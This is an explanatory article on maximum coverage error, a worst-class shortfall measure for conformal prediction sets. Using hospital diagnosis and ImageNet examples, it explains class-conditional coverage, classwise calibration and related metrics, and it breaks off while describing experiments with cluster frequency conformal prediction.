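# Maximum Coverage Error as a Worst-Case Fairness Measure for Multiclass Prediction Sets

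## Prediction sets and what their coverage guarantee promises

Maximum coverage error measures how far prediction sets fall short of their promised reliability for the worst-served class. An ordinary classifier returns a single label for each input, such as "normal" for a scan. A classifier that works with prediction sets returns a list of plausible labels, such as {normal, concussion}. The promised probability that the list contains the true label is called the target level and written 1 − α, so α = 0.1 gives a target level of 90%. The usual tool for building such sets is conformal prediction, a statistical method that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik began to develop in 1998. It works with any trained classifier, accurate or not, and assumes very little about the data.

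Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, describe a hypothetical case in which the promise holds and the system is still unfit for use. A doctor relies on software that lists likely diagnoses from CT images of the head, and the lists contain the actual diagnosis at least 90% of the time. The doctor then finds that the lists only ever contain common, fairly benign conditions and never include intracranial haemorrhage, which is rarer and can kill. The 90% guarantee still holds because it covers patients overall, and the patients with a haemorrhage are few enough to fall within the 10% whose lists can miss the actual diagnosis.

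### How standard calibration builds a set

Standard calibration, known as split conformal prediction, starts with a trained classifier and n labelled examples not used in training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure.

1. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly label y fits input x. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier assigns to the label.
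2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the n held-out examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, score every candidate label, and put into the prediction set each label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a hospital holds out nineteen labelled head scans and wants 90% coverage. The true diagnoses receive these scores, in increasing order: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.31, 0.37, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.93. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the threshold is the eighteenth smallest score, 0.78. Each prediction set therefore includes every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.22.

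Suppose a new scan arrives, and the classifier assigns 0.55 to normal, 0.30 to concussion, 0.10 to haemorrhage and 0.05 to tumour. The scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the set is {normal, concussion}. A less clear scan, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.18, would get three labels, and a scan given a 0.97 probability of normal would get one. Set size therefore roughly indicates how unsure the classifier is.

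The 90% comes from ranking the score of the new patient's true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, together with the nineteen calibration scores. If the new patient is no different in kind from the other nineteen, that score is equally likely to hold any of the twenty ranks. The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when the rank is eighteenth or lower, so the chance is 18/20. This holds however the classifier works and whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

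In general, for a new case (X, Y) and its prediction set C(X), the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1),

where the upper bound needs scores without ties. This is marginal coverage: the share of all cases whose set contains the true label. A bad classifier pays for its badness in set size. If the scores were pure noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, the sets would hold a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target.

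The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls a sequence of data points exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. This means the order of the cases carries no information, and the new case could just as well have been one of the calibration cases. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If a hospital calibrates on last year's scans and then buys a different scanner, the new scans may not be exchangeable with the old ones.

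The probability in the guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration data as well as over new patients, but a hospital calibrates once and keeps that threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the resulting coverage for independent data. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. With only 19 examples and the same target, it follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which leaves about an 8% chance that the true coverage is below 80%.

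### From all cases to one class

Class coverage is the same share computed only over cases whose true label is a given class k, written P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = k). For haemorrhage, it is the fraction of patients with a haemorrhage whose prediction set includes haemorrhage. This differs from the probability that a patient has a haemorrhage given that the set includes it, which also depends on how common the condition is.

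The law of total probability ties the two kinds of coverage together. Every case belongs to exactly one class, so

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σₖ P(Y = k) × P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = k).

Marginal coverage is the average of the class coverages, each weighted by how common its class is. If 70% of scans are normal, 25% show a concussion and 5% show a haemorrhage, and the class coverages are 96%, 92% and 0%, then marginal coverage is 0.672 + 0.230 + 0, or 90.2%. The doctor's system therefore meets its 90% target even though it covers none of the haemorrhages.

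The identity also gives a lower bound on each class's coverage. The misses within class k cannot exceed the misses overall, so if the class makes up a share p of all cases and marginal coverage is at least 1 − α, its coverage is at least 1 − α/p. A 90% target therefore guarantees at least 80% coverage for a class that makes up half of all cases, but guarantees nothing for a class that makes up 10% or less. Angelopoulos and Bates give the boundary case with two groups of people that make up 90% and 10% of the population. Sets that always cover the larger group and never the smaller one have exactly 90% marginal coverage.

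Real classifiers show milder versions of this. Ding and colleagues ran standard calibration at a 90% target on 50,000 examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. Marginal coverage was 89.8%, but the sets contained "water jug" for only 50.8% of the photographs of water jugs, while coverage for flamingos was 99.2%. If each class makes up about a thousandth of the data, coverage for water jugs could fall from 50.8% to zero and marginal coverage would drop by only about 0.05 percentage points.

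Coverage can differ between classes because standard calibration uses a single threshold for all of them. Each class has its own distribution of scores, and its coverage is the fraction of that distribution at or below the threshold. When the distributions are similar, coverage comes close to the target in every class. When a class is hard to classify, its true labels tend to get high scores, so more of them fall above the threshold, and higher coverage in the easy classes offsets the shortfall.

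### Four common scores

The choice of score affects which labels a set includes, and so which cases the sets miss. Four scores are common in experiments on class coverage.

The worked example uses the LAC (least ambiguous classifier) score, which is one minus the label's probability, so the set contains every label above a single probability cut-off. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) introduces APS, or adaptive prediction sets. APS sorts the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by the total probability of the labels down to and including it, usually with a small random adjustment. Labels are then added from the top of the list until the total reaches the threshold. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) proposes RAPS, a regularized version that keeps long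 tails of improbable labels out of the set by adding a penalty for every place a label sits below a chosen rank. SAPS, or sorted adaptive prediction sets, also sorts the labels by probability and admits them by a score that depends on their rank.

On the first scan above, haemorrhage scores 0.90 under LAC and 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.95 under APS (leaving out the random adjustment). Under RAPS, with a penalty of 0.1 for each place below the second, it scores 1.05. These scores are not comparable, because the hospital would have to calibrate a separate threshold for each method.

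LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it tends to cover hard subgroups too little and easy ones too much. Romano and colleagues attribute this to using the same probability cut-off for inputs where one label has nearly all the probability and inputs where many labels share it. In a ten-class simulation, they gave a rule of this type the true class probabilities, which ruled out modelling error, and its coverage on the worst-covered slice of inputs was still well below 90%. APS did not have this shortfall under the same conditions. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also credits APS with more even coverage across inputs, even when the probabilities are only estimates.

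That evenness can require much larger sets. On ImageNet, with a 90% target and one strong classifier, APS sets held 19 labels on average and RAPS sets held 2. The difference came from the bottom of the sorted list, where the probabilities are tiny and their order is mostly chance. Some true labels end up there, and APS has to include many other labels to cover them.

All four scores satisfy the marginal guarantee, but under standard calibration none guarantees coverage for any particular class. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026) point out in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* that such methods are designed mainly for marginal coverage and small sets, rather than to address disparities between classes. Even APS, the most even-handed of the four by design, is meant to even out coverage across inputs rather than across classes.

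### Why every class is possible and every input is not

A patient might reasonably want a stronger guarantee than either kind of coverage gives, such as a set that is 90% reliable for patients with exactly the same scan and history. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Coverage for every input, which requires P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for essentially every x, would rule this out.

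No method can guarantee this for all data distributions and still return informative sets, at least when the inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input ever comes up twice. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives a short proof. Let x be any scan and y any label, for example a scan of a plainly healthy brain and the label "tumour". Suppose a second population is identical to the real one except that a tiny fraction ε of its cases are scan x with label y. In that population, everyone with scan x has a tumour, so a method with the guarantee must list "tumour" for x with probability at least 90%. But a sample of n cases contains one of these added cases with probability at most nε. The method therefore gets the same data from both populations nearly all the time, so in the real one it must also list "tumour" for x with probability at least 90% − nε. Since ε can be arbitrarily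 small, that probability must be at least 90%.

The same argument works for every label. With four diagnoses, each must appear in the set for any given scan with probability at least 90%, so the average set holds at least 3.6 diagnoses. With a thousand classes, it holds at least 900. A method that ignored the scan and listed every label 90% of the time and none the other 10% would do just as well.

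Weakening the requirement slightly does not help much. Barber and colleagues considered requiring 95% coverage only within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to run an ordinary method at 99.5%, which makes the predictions much wider. For numerical outcomes such as blood pressure, they proved that no method can do essentially better than this kind of fix. Researchers have since turned mostly to approximations. In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, for example, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) study when coverage for each input approaches the target as the data grow. This convergence requires further assumptions about the data and the score.

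The argument does not apply to coverage per class, because classes recur. Even if no scan appears twice, a calibration set can contain two hundred haemorrhages, and their scores are direct evidence of where the threshold for haemorrhage should lie. Classwise calibration sets a separate threshold for each class from that class's own examples, and it guarantees the target coverage in every class under the same assumption of exchangeability. It needs enough examples of each class, however. At a 90% target, a class with fewer than nine has no finite threshold, so its label goes into every set. The same reasoning applies to groups of people if the data record who belongs to each group, which makes equalized coverage attainable.

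Ding and colleagues add that in many classification problems it is more natural to condition on the class. The label of a dog photograph is "dog", with no randomness. Once the threshold is set, coverage for that one photograph is whether its set contains "dog", while coverage over all photographs of dogs is a measurable rate.

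## How maximum coverage error is defined

Once every class has its own coverage rate, the natural worst-case question is how far the lowest rate falls below the promised level. Lavi and colleagues call this figure the maximum coverage error, or MaxCE:

MaxCE = max over classes c of [(1 − α) − Cov_c]₊

Here Cov_c is the coverage of class c measured on test data, and [u]₊ equals u if u is positive and zero otherwise. MaxCE is the largest amount by which any class's coverage falls below the target, or zero if every class reaches the target. Its highest possible value is the target itself, which occurs when the prediction sets for examples of some class never contain the true label.

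Suppose the hospital adds skull fracture as a fifth diagnosis and tests its software on 1,000 new scans, with a target of 90%.

| True diagnosis | Scans | Sets containing it | Class coverage | Target minus coverage | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 600 | 576 | 96% | −6 points | 0 |
| Concussion | 200 | 184 | 92% | −2 points | 0 |
| Skull fracture | 100 | 88 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
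| Tumour | 60 | 48 | 80% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Haemorrhage | 40 | 26 | 65% | 25 points | 25 points |

The largest shortfall is 25 percentage points, so MaxCE is 0.25. Marginal coverage is 922 out of 1,000, or 92.2%, which is above the target.

### What each part of the formula does

The formula compares each class's coverage with the promised 90%, not with the coverage of other classes. If all five diagnoses had 80% coverage, MaxCE would be 0.10 even though their coverage was equal. If one had 91% and the rest had 99%, MaxCE would be zero despite the 8-point difference.

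The target also need not be the same for every class. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) allows each class its own required level, 1 − α_c. A hospital could require 99% coverage for haemorrhage and 85% for concussion. MaxCE can be calculated with these levels instead of a common target, and haemorrhage then falls short by 34 percentage points instead of 25.

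Only shortfalls count, so the 96% coverage of normal scans is not an error. A perfect classifier that always returns only the correct label has 100% coverage for every class, so its MaxCE is zero. A measure that counted deviations in both directions would give it an error of 10 points against a 90% target. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this classifier would have to return an empty set a tenth of the time to hit 90% exactly. Combining over-coverage and under-coverage can also hide failures, which is why *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) reports them separately.

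Because MaxCE takes the maximum, the result in the table depends only on haemorrhage. Tumour coverage could rise from 80% to 90%, or fall to 66%, and MaxCE would stay at 0.25. If a method fixed 99 of 100 classes but left the worst one unchanged, MaxCE would not improve. It is therefore good for detecting severe failures but rather poor for measuring progress, and Lavi and colleagues use it as a secondary diagnostic to check whether a better average hides such a failure.

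The maximum also matters for anyone who sets thresholds class by class. *Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) proves that if shifting any class's threshold changes that class's coverage by at most L times the size of the shift, then worst-class coverage changes by at most L times the largest shift. A small average error in the thresholds does not give the same protection, because one badly set threshold can lower worst-class coverage even when the others are accurate.

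MaxCE does not weight classes by frequency. Haemorrhages make up 4% of the scans, so their 25-point shortfall would add only one point to a frequency-weighted average, but it counts in full in MaxCE. The formula does not weight classes by seriousness either, so a 25-point shortfall on a harmless condition would give the same score. A hospital that cares more about some diagnoses has to reflect this in the separate targets α_c.

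### The true value and the test estimate

The number in the table is an estimate from 1,000 scans. The true maximum coverage error is calculated from each class's true coverage, meaning its coverage over an unlimited supply of patients with that condition. The software missed 14 of 40 haemorrhages, but with another 40 patients it might have missed 11 or 17. The maximum tends to come from a class whose coverage was worse in the test by chance, so the measured figure is too high on average.

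The true MaxCE describes one calibrated system, while the guarantee for classwise calibration averages over possible calibration samples. A true MaxCE of zero is therefore harder to reach than the guarantee suggests. With 19 calibration examples per class, each class separately has an 8% chance of true coverage below 80%. If a system has 100 classes, each calibrated on its own 19 examples, about eight can be expected to fall below 80%, and the chance that none does is less than one in a thousand. So the system's true MaxCE almost certainly exceeds 0.10, even though the guarantee holds for every class.

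A guarantee on MaxCE must hold for all classes at once. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, give a calibration rule that brings every class up to the target coverage simultaneously, with a chosen level of confidence. This rule needs more data than ordinary classwise calibration. With 100 classes, a 90% target and 90% confidence, it needs at least 73 labelled examples of a class to give that class a finite threshold, compared with nine for ordinary classwise calibration.

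### Measures that are easy to confuse with it

Worst-class coverage gives nearly the same information as MaxCE. In the table, worst-class coverage is 65% and the target is 90%, so MaxCE is 0.25. However, MaxCE is zero whenever the worst class meets the target, whether its coverage is 91% or 99%. Interpreting MaxCE also requires knowing the target. A value of 0.20 means worst-class coverage is 75% if the target was 95%, but 60% if the target was 80%.

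Unlike MaxCE, the largest two-sided error also counts over-coverage. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so with a 90% target no class can be above the target by more than 0.10, and the two measures agree whenever MaxCE is 0.10 or more. They can differ for good systems, where MaxCE is lower. If four classes have 99% coverage and the fifth has 85%, the largest two-sided error is 0.09, which comes from the four best-covered classes, while MaxCE is 0.05.

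The spread between the best and worst class does not depend on the target coverage. It is 31 points in the table, and it would grow to 35 if coverage of normal scans rose to 100%, although nobody would be worse off. Measures of fairness between groups of people often have this form. For example, *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) uses the worst gap between any two groups. Other measures, which *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) calls max-gap measures, compare each group with the average over groups. The average of the five class coverages is 84.2%, so haemorrhage would be 19.2 points below average.

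Maximum calibration error has a similar name, but it measures the accuracy of a classifier's stated probabilities. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, compares the average stated probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right, and takes the largest difference. This can be zero even when MaxCE is as high as possible. Suppose the software gave every patient the same probabilities, equal to the frequencies in the table: 60% normal, 20% concussion, 10% fracture, 6% tumour and 4% haemorrhage. Each probability would be right on average, so the maximum calibration error would be zero. Sets listing the three most likely diagnoses would reach 90% marginal coverage but leave out every tumour and haemorrhage, so MaxCE would be 0.90.

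### Where the measure comes from

Lavi and colleagues do not list MaxCE among their contributions, and its parts are older than their paper. In 2016, Sadinle and colleagues studied the requirement behind it, a minimum level of coverage in every class. If the minimum is the same for every class, MaxCE is zero exactly when this requirement holds.

Earlier work also used the worst-case form. In 2020 Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed a criterion called SSCV, which groups cases by the size of their prediction sets. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) defines SSCV as the largest deviation from target coverage in any of these groups. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) uses the term "max coverage gap" for differences between protected groups when the outcome is a number.

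Other papers compute the same shortfall for each class but summarise it differently. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) averages it over classes, while *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (2024) reports the share of classes with a shortfall. The 2026 paper therefore supplies a convenient name and formula, but it can hardly be credited with the idea.

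In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) give a formula for the "CCV gap" that looks like MaxCE, but they describe the gap as a mean. Their results support the description. For one model tested on sketches with a 90% coverage target, the reported gap is 0.068, but the worst class has zero coverage, so the maximum would be 0.90.

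### How the choice of classes changes the result

A class with no test cases has no measured coverage, because the fraction is 0/0. The practical solution is to skip it, and Sharma and Dutta score only classes with at least five test cases. Skipping classes can lower MaxCE, possibly by a lot, but never raise it, because the maximum is taken over fewer classes. In Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs that Ding, Fermanian and Salmon used, 69% of the 1,081 species have fewer than ten test photographs. Requiring at least ten would exclude these rare species, which a worst-case measure is supposed to protect. A reported MaxCE should therefore include the number of classes scored.

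MaxCE depends on how the hospital divides cases into classes, even with plenty of data. Suppose the forty haemorrhages are of two types, with twenty patients each, and the sets contain "haemorrhage" for 18 patients with one type and 8 with the other. If the hospital scores the types separately, the worst coverage is 40% and MaxCE doubles to 0.50, although the prediction sets are the same. If it instead pools tumours and haemorrhages as "urgent findings", coverage of the pooled class is 74 out of 100 and MaxCE drops to 0.16.

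In general, the coverage of a pooled class is a weighted average of the coverages of its parts, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of these. Pooling classes therefore never raises MaxCE, and splitting them never lowers it, as long as the prediction sets stay the same. In the extreme case, with a separate class for every test scan, a single miss would give the maximum score of 0.90. The difference in MaxCE between a ten-class system and a thousand-class system is therefore weak evidence of which is better made.

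Coverage can also be low for groups that cut across classes. For example, the sets might fail mostly for patients scanned on an old machine, spread over all five diagnoses. Worst-slab coverage, one of the measures in *Softmax is not Enough*, is the lowest coverage found in a search over slices of the input data. Each slice must contain a minimum share of the cases, so that a handful of misses can't determine the result. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes training a second classifier to predict which sets will miss. If its predictions beat a constant guess of 90%, coverage depends on the input in some way, even if no one has identified the group affected.

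Two systems can also have the same MaxCE but very different numbers of classes below the target. Suppose the target is 90% and each system handles 100 classes. System A has 91% coverage in ninety-nine classes and 65% in the last. System B has 97% coverage in fifty common classes and 65% in fifty rare ones, which together make up a fifth of all cases. System B still has 90.6% marginal coverage, and both systems have a MaxCE of 0.25. Telling them apart requires a count of the classes below the target, which is one for System A and fifty for System B.

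### Why set size has to accompany it

The easiest way to get a perfect MaxCE of zero is to return every label for every input. Every class then has 100% coverage, but the doctor learns nothing. Han and colleagues note that this rule needs no labelled data, so covering every class does not by itself show that a method is good. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses the rule mentioned earlier, which lists every label 90% of the time and none otherwise, as its example of a trivial method. That rule also has a true MaxCE of zero.

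Any method can lower its MaxCE by loosening its thresholds, because adding labels to a set never reduces the coverage of any class. In the plant study, Ding and colleagues ran standard calibration at a 90% target and got sets of 1.57 species on average, but coverage was below 50% for 421 of the 1,081 species, so MaxCE was above 0.40. Classwise calibration left no species below 50% and looks much better by MaxCE alone, but its sets contained 780 species on average, too many to be useful for identifying a plant.

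Sadinle and colleagues avoid the problem by treating coverage as a constraint. Among all rules that reach the required coverage in every class, they look for the one with the smallest average set. If the true probabilities were known, the best rule would include a label whenever its probability exceeded the threshold for that class, with each threshold just low enough to reach the required coverage. Real methods usually miss the target in some classes, so a comparison between them has to hold set size fixed instead. Octadion and colleagues shift all of a method's thresholds by the same amount until its average set reaches a common size, then compare the worst classes.

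## Why averages hide badly served classes

Most comparisons of prediction-set methods rank them by an average or a count over classes. Either can look good even when one class gets almost no coverage, and two limits show how low that class's coverage can be.

### How little an average promises to one class

The first limit, as shown earlier, is that marginal coverage of 1 − α guarantees coverage of only 1 − α/p for a class that makes up a share p of all cases. Such a class can therefore fall short of the target by as much as α(1 − p)/p, capped at 1 − α, the target itself. With a 90% target, a class with a fifth of all cases can fall short by 40 points, and a class with a tenth or less can have zero coverage.

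A system can reach 90% average coverage with zero coverage for many classes, as long as those classes together make up a tenth of the cases and the sets cover everything else. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is 100 classes. The number can be far higher when a few classes supply most of the data. If the rarest 800 of 1,000 plant species supply a tenth of the photographs, all 800 can have zero coverage while average coverage is still 90%.

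Raising the marginal coverage target is an inefficient way to protect rare classes, because the target must be close to 100%. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for a class that makes up 1% of cases requires 99.9% marginal coverage. For a class that makes up 0.1% of cases, it requires 99.99%.

The bound describes the worst possible system. Real systems are usually much better, but they tend to err in the same direction. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees*, note that standard methods tend to over-cover common classes and under-cover rare ones. Ding and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Löfström and colleagues that found this pattern in problems with only two to four classes. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) reports the same pattern in drug discovery, where a model searches a large library of compounds for the few that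 might work. Standard calibration under-covered the minority class, and using a separate threshold for each class fixed this.

Macro-coverage is the plain mean of the class coverages. It gives every class the same weight, which stops common classes from dominating the average. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the first calibration method that guarantees macro-coverage for a finite sample. Macro-coverage can still hide a badly served class, because the same bound applies to any set of weights. With K classes of equal weight, macro-coverage of 1 − α guarantees each class a coverage of only 1 − Kα, which is zero once there are ten classes and the target is 90%.

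The guarantee also allows unequal weights, so a user can make rare classes count for more. If there are 1,000 classes and the rarest 100 get ten times the weight of the others, each rare class has a weight of 10/1,900, or about 0.5%. That is still far below the 10% a single class needs before the bound guarantees anything for it.

### The measures in common use

Besides marginal coverage and MaxCE, researchers use at least seven other summaries of class coverage. The table below gives their formulas and their values in the hospital example, with MaxCE for comparison. Coverage in that example was 96% for normal scans, 92% for concussion, 88% for skull fracture, 80% for tumour and 65% for haemorrhage. In the formulas, K is the number of classes, c_k is the coverage of class k, w_k is its share of all cases and t is the target 1 − α. The shortfall s_k is t − c_k, or zero if class k reaches the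 target.

| Measure | Formula | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage gap (CovGap) | (1/K) Σ abs(c_k − t) | 9.0 points |
| Average under-coverage | (1/K) Σ s_k | 7.4 points |
| Prevalence-weighted under-coverage | Σ w_k s_k | 1.8 points |
| Share of classes covered | fraction of classes with c_k ≥ t | 40% |
| Share below 50% | fraction of classes with c_k ≤ 0.5 | 0% |
| Macro-coverage | (1/K) Σ c_k | 84.2% |
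| Worst-tenth coverage | mean c_k over the lowest tenth of classes | 65% |
| MaxCE | largest s_k | 25 points |

(A tenth of five classes is half a class, so worst-tenth coverage here is just the coverage of haemorrhage.)

Ding and colleagues use CovGap as their main measure in their 2023 study. In the later plant study, Ding and colleagues report average under-coverage, the share of classes with coverage below 50%, and macro-coverage, which they say suits users who can accept a few poorly covered classes if the average is high. Lavi and colleagues rank methods by the share of classes covered, and Octadion and colleagues report coverage for the worst tenth of classes as well as for the worst class.

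Unlike the under-coverage measures, CovGap also counts coverage above the target as an error. This affected the 2023 study's experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, sorted here into 663 families. With an average of ten calibration examples per family, CovGap was 8.7 points for classwise calibration and 7.0 for standard calibration. The classwise sets held 469 labels on average, largely because every set includes all families with fewer than nine examples. Each of these families has 100% coverage and adds a 10-point error to the sum. Lavi and colleagues use under-coverage instead because CovGap penalises a method whose marginal coverage is above the target.

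The second limit concerns average under-coverage. The largest of K non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum, and the sum is K times the average. Therefore

average under-coverage ≤ MaxCE ≤ K × average under-coverage.

The left bound holds with equality when every class falls short by the same amount, and the right bound does when a single class has the whole shortfall. In the hospital example, the upper limit is 5 × 7.4 = 37 points, and MaxCE is 25. With 1,000 classes, the limit is much looser. If one class has zero coverage and every other class reaches the 90% target, average under-coverage is 0.0009, which rounds to 0.001 in a table with three decimal places.

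Weighting by prevalence can shrink the average further. If the class with zero coverage makes up one case in 10,000, it adds 0.00009 to the weighted average. In general, a class's shortfall can be as large as the weighted average divided by the class's share of cases, so this limit is loosest for the rarest classes.

Worst-tenth coverage, a compromise between the mean and the minimum, can also hide a single failure. With 1,000 classes, it is the average coverage of the worst 100. If one of these has zero coverage and the other 99 each have 90%, worst-tenth coverage is 89.1%, which looks harmless.

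### Two predictors that the measures rank in opposite order

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two systems that each handle 100 equally common conditions and aim for 90% coverage. System A covers 98 conditions at 92% and the other 2 at 10%. System B covers 50 at 94% and 50 at 86%.

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CovGap | 3.56 points | 4 points | A |
| Average under-coverage | 0.016 | 0.020 | A |
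| Share of classes covered | 98% | 50% | A |
| Macro-coverage | 90.36% | 90% | A |
| Share below 50% | 2% | 0% | B |
| Worst-tenth coverage | 75.6% | 86% | B |
| MaxCE | 0.80 | 0.04 | B |

The conditions are equally common here, so marginal coverage equals macro-coverage and weighted under-coverage equals the unweighted average. System A therefore does better on six measures and System B on three.

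If all misses are equally harmful, A does less harm than B. Among 10,000 patients, 100 with each condition, A's sets miss the true diagnosis for 964, while B's miss it for 1,000. A's failure is also easy to describe, so the hospital could tell its doctors never to rely on the software for those two conditions.

But that advice requires knowing which two conditions they are, and the averages don't even show that there is a problem. Of A's 964 misses, 180 fall on the 200 patients with those conditions. Under A, a patient with one of them has a 90% chance of getting a set that leaves out the true diagnosis, whereas under B no patient's chance is above 14%. If doctors use the sets to rule out diagnoses, A is worse for these patients than having no set, because it would usually lead doctors to rule out the correct diagnosis.

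The disagreement arises because average under-coverage depends only on the total shortfall, so one class that is 80 points short counts the same as twenty classes that are 4 points short. Lavi and colleagues define their weighted version with an exponent, which they set to 1 in their own results. Setting it to 2 squares each shortfall before averaging. System A then scores 0.0128 and System B scores 0.0008, so the ranking reverses and B is better by a factor of sixteen.

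The share of classes covered has a worse defect, because it can rise when a system stops covering some classes. Suppose that small sets limit a system to an average class coverage of 81%, again over 100 equally common classes. If every class has 81% coverage, none reaches the 90% target and MaxCE is 0.09. If the system never covers ten of the classes, it can bring the other ninety to exactly 90%. The share of classes covered then rises from 0% to 90%, while MaxCE worsens to 0.90. CovGap, average under-coverage and macro-coverage are the same in both cases.

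MaxCE doesn't measure how many classes fall short. A system that covers all 100 conditions at 86% has the same MaxCE as System B, but it misses 1,400 patients out of 10,000 instead of 1,000. An average would show this difference, so an evaluation needs both measures.

*Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity* (2025) uses the worst-class coverage gap to check an improvement in average set size. It adds a penalty to the conformity score, based on how similar the classes are, to make prediction sets smaller. In one experiment with 100 image classes and a 95% coverage target, a version of the penalty produced smaller average sets in 98 of 100 trials. The worst-class coverage gap did not change much overall, and it often narrowed somewhat with the LAC and SAPS scores. This is fairly good evidence that the smaller sets did not come from giving one class much lower coverage.

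### ImageNet in 2023 and 2026

In the 2023 ImageNet case described earlier, marginal coverage was almost exactly on target, but coverage for water jugs was 50.8%, so MaxCE was at least 0.39.

In their main ImageNet experiments with the LAC score, Ding and colleagues found a CovGap of about 5.2 points for standard calibration. Raising coverage for one of the 1,000 classes from 50.8% to 90% would lower CovGap by 0.04 points, to 5.16, which still rounds to 5.2. They also found that CovGap behaves much like the fraction of classes that are at least 10 points below the target. CovGap is therefore a reasonable guide to how common bad coverage is, but neither measure shows how far the worst class falls below the target.

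In a more recent example, Octadion and colleagues deleted the calibration data of 300 ImageNet classes and applied a shared threshold to them. On one split of the data, macro-coverage of these classes was 90.4%, but coverage was only 75.7% for the worst tenth, 73.1% for the worst twentieth and 65.8% for the worst class.

They also calculated what threshold adjustments could achieve with access to the test labels, which no real method has. With the average set size held fixed, coverage of the worst class rose to 79.2% and worst-tenth coverage to 83.9%, but macro-coverage fell to 88.1%. Anyone comparing the two results by macro-coverage would have rejected the adjustment, even though it raised the worst class's coverage by more than 13 points.

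### A method that wins on the count and loses on the worst class

The paper that named MaxCE contains the clearest example of measures conflicting on real data. In it, Lavi and colleagues propose cluster frequency conformal prediction (CFCP), which aims to correct a classifier's probabilities by using the true labels of similar examples.

1. Sort the training examples into clusters, using the classifier's internal representation of each one, so that examples the network treats as similar end up together.
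2. Use part of the calibration data to estimate how often each label occurs in each cluster.
3. For a new input, find the nearest clusters and average their label frequencies, with more weight on the nearer ones.
4. Blend this average with the classifier's own probabilities. The local frequencies get more weight when one cluster is clearly the nearest and when the nearby clusters hold plenty of calibration data.
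5. Apply one of the usual scores to the blended probabilities, and use the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold for all classes.

Suppose the label "horse" has a frequency of 80% around a new photograph, the classifier gives it a probability of 50%, and the local frequencies get a weight of 0.6. The blended probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The CFCP experiments used four datasets and a 90% coverage target. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 equally common classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-V2 is a separate test set of 10,000 photographs for the same classes, tested with the classifier and calibration from ImageNet. WOS-46985 contains about 47,000 scientific abstracts from the Web of Science database, in 134 research areas of unequal size. Each dataset was tested with all four scores (LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS), for sixteen comparisons in total,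 and each result was averaged over five random splits of the data.

CFCP was compared with standard calibration, classwise calibration and three other methods. Clustered calibration, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, groups classes with similar score distributions and sets one threshold per group. Neighbourhood calibration gives more weight to calibration examples close to the new input. RC3P is a form of classwise calibration that also limits how far down the classifier's ranking a label may be.

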